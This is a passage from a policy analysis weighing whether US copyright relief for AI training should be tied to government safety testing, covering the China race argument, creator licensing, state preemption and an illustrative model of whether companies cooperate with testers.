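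Chinese developers also have less freedom, at least on paper, than the "unfettered access" Lehane described. *给AI模型训练商的中国法合规清单* (蔡 and 邱, 2026), written for the law firm Jincheng Tongda, is a compliance checklist for companies that train models in China. It covers the limits of the exemptions for using other people's works and the standards from three cases on AI-generated content. In September the state newspaper China Daily ran an opinion piece defending creators, *Creator rights must not be erased by GenAI* (2026).

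Neither source shows that Chinese courts often punish developers over training. One comes from lawyers, who have a commercial reason to warn of legal risk, and the other is a newspaper column, not a statement of policy. The U.S. Department of Justice was more cautious than Lehane, referring to competitors in countries that "do not consistently respect" American intellectual property law.

If judges required licenses for training data, American companies could still buy some of what they need. Copyright Alliance's *AI Copyright Licensing* cites a publishers' brief that lists more than 30 direct deals between AI companies and owners of written works. It values the licensing market at $2.5 billion and projects that it will reach $30 billion within the decade. The figures date from 2025 and come from an industry that wants judges to recognize this market, so the projection deserves little weight.

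The copyright scholar Matthew Sag replies that such deals cover a tiny fraction of the data frontier models need. He argues that licensing can work for millions of rights, as it does for songs through the music society ASCAP, but not for billions. To use invented numbers, if a developer wanted a billion works and each owner accepted $1, the fees would be $1 billion. If finding and signing up each owner cost $5, that would add $5 billion. A large company could pay the fees, but a start-up could afford neither the fees nor the cost of signing up owners.

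There is little public evidence on how much worse a model would be without unlicensed works. Lehane's own submission allows a rough estimate, because it includes the rule of thumb that a model's intelligence equals the logarithm of the resources used to train and run it. Under that rule, every tenfold increase in resources adds the same amount of intelligence, and halving the resources would remove only about 30 percent of that amount (log₁₀ 2 ≈ 0.30).

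That would be a setback, but it would not come close to ending the race. The rule may understate the damage, because extra computing power cannot fully replace good writing, and well-edited books and journalism may be worth more than their share of the training text. License fees would also add to an existing price disadvantage, since Kimi K3.1 Pro costs half as much to use as Claude Opus 5.5.

The Justice Department's modest claim that paid licensing would hamper innovation and help foreign competitors is therefore believable. This evidence does not support Lehane's claim that losing fair use would effectively end the race. Someone who takes the race seriously can still draw a milder conclusion. Lee (2025), a law professor, told a Senate hearing that America's national priority in AI "counsels caution", and cited the Supreme Court's advice in an earlier technology case to decide no more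 than necessary.

The argument that the race with China is too close for license fees also counts against the safety testing that companies have offered. If the American lead is four months, a 30-day wait before release uses up about a quarter of it. The real loss would be smaller, since a company can keep improving a model while officials test it.

### Creators as unwilling funders

The Copyright Alliance represents more than two million creators and 15,000 organizations. In its March filing, *Request for Information on the Development of an Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), the group warned that changing copyright law could oblige creators to "unfairly subsidize" generative AI. Developers pay for chips and cloud computing, and nobody has suggested that Nvidia give away its chips to help the country beat China. The group argued that licenses are likewise a cost of doing business.

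The comparison works only if creators own what developers are taking. Nvidia owns its chips, but a copyright covers only some uses of a work, and the courts have not settled whether training is fair use. If it is, creators never had the right to charge for it, and a statute saying so would not take away anything they were owed. If it is not, the statute would transfer money from creators to developers, and "subsidize" would be the right word.

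Even an uncertain copyright claim is worth money, because a developer may buy a license partly to avoid a lawsuit. Congress would remove that pressure by declaring training lawful. In a second filing, *Request for Information; Regulatory Reform on Artificial Intelligence* (2025), the Copyright Alliance argued that even proposals for an exception do harm, because they encourage developers to wait for a law more favorable to them instead of negotiating now.

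Some of the Alliance's other arguments are weaker. It says the main copyright industries contributed more than $2 trillion to the American economy in 2023 and employed 11.6 million people, but these figures measure the industries' total size, not what they would lose. It also warns that without new human work, models would train on one another's output and collapse. The *Nature* study it cites found this effect when models learn "indiscriminately" from such output, but developers can filter what they use, and people would not stop writing altogether.

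Newspapers objected more angrily. Axios' *Alden newspapers slam OpenAI's, Google's AI proposals* (2025) reported that the Alden group's papers urged the government to reject the "self-serving proposals" from OpenAI and Google. Columbia Journalism Review quoted an editorial that used the China argument against the companies, saying that protecting owners' rights is "precisely what distinguishes the United States from communist China". This argument is about what the country should stand for, so measuring the gap between models cannot settle it.

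Authors disagree about AI training. In its *RFI Response Artificial Intelligence Action Plan* (2025), Authors Alliance, which also speaks for writers, found a strong argument for fair use and favored legislation to recognize it. A scholar who wants as many readers as possible may gain from training, while a novelist who lives on royalties may not.

The Copyright Alliance's position on who should decide has also shifted depending on the proposal. In 2025 it wanted judges to settle fair use case by case and saw no need to change the law. The Copyright Alliance (2026) then praised the White House for leaving the question to the courts, but in the same statement applauded the copyright provisions of Senator Blackburn's draft, which would take the question away from the courts. The Alliance's filings also quote OpenAI telling the Copyright Office in 2023 that new legislation "would be premature".

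### Tests that miss the harm

Testing whether a model can help someone make bioweapons does not benefit an illustrator whose pictures the developer copied. Supporters of an exchange can answer that trades normally involve unlike things, but the people trading normally agree to the trade. The illustrator would be made worse off by a bargain between the developer and the government that she had not agreed to.

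Officials could reduce the mismatch by asking for records of training data along with the model. They could build on NIST's September 2025 outline of a standard for documenting AI datasets and models, which the Copyright Alliance cites in its October 2025 filing. The Alliance wants developers to keep public, searchable records of the unlicensed works they use. Such records would help creators enforce their rights, so companies would resist adding them to a safety test.

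### What states would give up

State residents would no longer be able to rely on state officials to act when the federal government does not. How much they lose depends on how much state law Congress preempts. Musicians, for example, rely on state laws against unauthorized copies of their voices. The Recording Academy (2026) welcomed the White House framework's assurance that a national standard should not override states' traditional police powers, meaning their general authority to protect their people. It thought this might preserve these protections in Tennessee, Illinois and California.

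Roberts replies that states are poorly equipped to regulate a complex technology tied to national security. That is a reasonable argument for federal rules on weapons risks, but a weak one for federal control over the use of a singer's voice. He suggests something narrower than much of his rhetoric implies: federal law could govern the training, testing and deployment of frontier models, while states kept control over uses such as job interviews. He concedes that even this line might be hard to draw.

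Under OpenAI's 2025 offer, residents would have given up enforceable state rules in return for a partnership that a company could leave. Residents would get more from mandatory federal duties, provided those duties applied before the state rules lapsed.

### The price of entry

A large company can assign engineers to government testing and wait a month to release a product, but this is harder for a start-up with ten employees and six months of cash. Lehane offered access to the partnership for companies of every size and a sandbox for start-ups, but access does not cover the cost of staff. Publicly funding the tests, or exempting models below a certain level of capability, would help start-ups more.

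A fair use law would help some small AI developers and hurt others. Lehane argued that unpredictable access to data hurts newer companies with limited budgets, and the Justice Department warned that only the largest companies might be able to pay for licenses. But the Copyright Alliance says many small and medium-sized AI companies have built their entire businesses on licensed work. If Congress let everyone train on copyrighted work without a license, those companies would have paid for something their competitors got for free.

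### A model of the company's choice

Suppose a company is deciding whether to cooperate with government testers. Let *p* be the chance that cooperating brings legal relief, *V* the value of that relief, and *C* the cost of delay and disclosure. Cooperation pays if

*pV* > *C*, or equivalently *p* > *C*/*V*.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that relief is worth $400 million to the company and cooperation costs it $100 million. The chance of relief must exceed 100/400, or one in four, for cooperation to be worthwhile. At a 20 percent chance, the expected relief is worth only $80 million, so the company should refuse.

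Delay could easily make up most of the cost. A product that earns 1,000 a year in profit would lose about 82 from a 30-day delay, so if the total cost is 100, disclosure accounts for only 18. In that case, shortening the test would attract more companies than strengthening confidentiality.

The chance *p* should include only what cooperation adds. Suppose Congress has a 30 percent chance of preempting state law for everyone, and one company's cooperation raises it to 40 percent. The company gains only the added 10 percentage points, which are worth 40, but loses 100. It would do better to stay out and hope that others cooperate. Reserving relief for companies that cooperate avoids this problem, but most of the bills in Congress would give relief to everyone.

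Two further terms bring the model closer to the events of 2026. Testing can benefit the company directly, for instance by finding security flaws before criminals do; call this benefit *B*. Refusing can also bring a penalty *F*, such as an export-control letter, with probability *q*. The condition becomes

*p* > (*C* − *B* − *qF*)/*V*.

| Invented case | Value of relief | Net cost of cooperating | Chance of relief needed |
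|---|---|---|---|
| Starting case | 400 | 100 | Over 25% |
| Relief covers only a few state laws | 120 | 100 | Over 83% |
| Testing is worth 60 to the company | 400 | 40 | Over 10% |
| Testing is worth 120 to the company | 400 | −20 | None |
| Refusal carries a 20% risk of losing 600 | 400 | −20 | None |
| Small developer | 50 | 40 | Over 80% |

A company that gains more than it loses by cooperating will do so even with no prospect of relief from state law. If it already gives access freely, Congress would be giving up state law for something the government has. If the government can compel access, the company bears the burden anyway, and Congress again has no need to offer relief.

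Five large developers have accepted testing without legal relief, so the two cases with a negative net cost probably describe the situation better than the starting case, at least for them. The administration has also helped the industry on copyright without announcing any conditions. In addition to the Justice Department's brief supporting the industry, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick pressed other governments on the subject at a meeting in North Carolina, according to CTV News' *US urges G20 countries to allow AI training on creators' work*.

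In the model, cooperation is a yes-or-no choice, which makes compulsion look better than it is. A company under threat can hand over its AI system and still be slow to answer questions. Regulatory relief might be worth offering in return for extra help, such as prompt answers, but it would have to be a smaller concession than ending state regulation.

### Testing without a deal on data

Mandatory testing is the cleanest way to separate government access to models from the copyright dispute. Every developer above a set level of capability would have to submit its models, however courts ruled on copyright. Officials could test models from companies that refuse to volunteer, and creators would not have to accept weaker training-data rules in return. Congress would still have to pass the law and fund the testers. OpenAI accepted mandatory evaluation in its June 2026 blueprint but still wanted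 preemption.

Congress could then decide the rules for training data separately. *The economics of copyright and AI* (Peukert 2025), a study for the European Parliament, compares the economic effects of several policies, including a free exception, an exception with an opt-out, a licensing market and a statutory license. A government could choose any of these regardless of what it decided about testing.

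Collective licensing, which the White House asked Congress to consider, would make a licensing market easier to use, because one body sells a single license for all its members' works and divides the fees among them. *Collective Management Bridging Copyright History and the AI Future* (2026), from the Copyright Clearance Center (CCC), traces the method to music, where nobody could negotiate separately for every public performance. CCC sells such licenses, so it has an interest in recommending them. Its annual license for companies has included some AI rights since 2024, covering millions of works, according to Chambers' *Trade Marks and Copyright 2026* (2026).

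Sag's objection about scale still applies, since a voluntary body can license only the works of owners who join. Dividing the money is also hard. A $1 billion fund spread evenly over a billion works would pay $1 for each, before expenses, and there is no agreed way to measure how much a particular article improved a model. A statutory license would cover owners who never joined, but it has few supporters. AI Progress opposed it on the industry's behalf in 2025, and Chambers warns that compulsory terms could hold back both technology and the market.

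Congress could instead grant legal relief only to developers that pass their safety tests and pay into a fund for creators. This answers the complaint that creators would pay for other people's benefit, but it weakens developers' incentive to cooperate. In the starting case, a fee of 150, due only if relief arrives, cuts the value of relief from 400 to 250. For cooperation to be worthwhile, the chance of relief must then exceed 40 percent (100/250) instead of 25 percent.

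Each dollar such a deal gave creators would make companies slightly less willing to have their models tested. A developer might reject the whole deal over royalties, and the government would then be unable to test a model that could help someone build a weapon. If the rules were separate, a company could fight the royalties in court for years and still have to submit its model for testing.

Linking the issues has one political advantage, since a package can attract votes that neither part would get alone. A senator who cares mainly about songwriters might support a safety-testing bill that also paid songwriters. But the package can also lose votes, and opponents of either part could block both.
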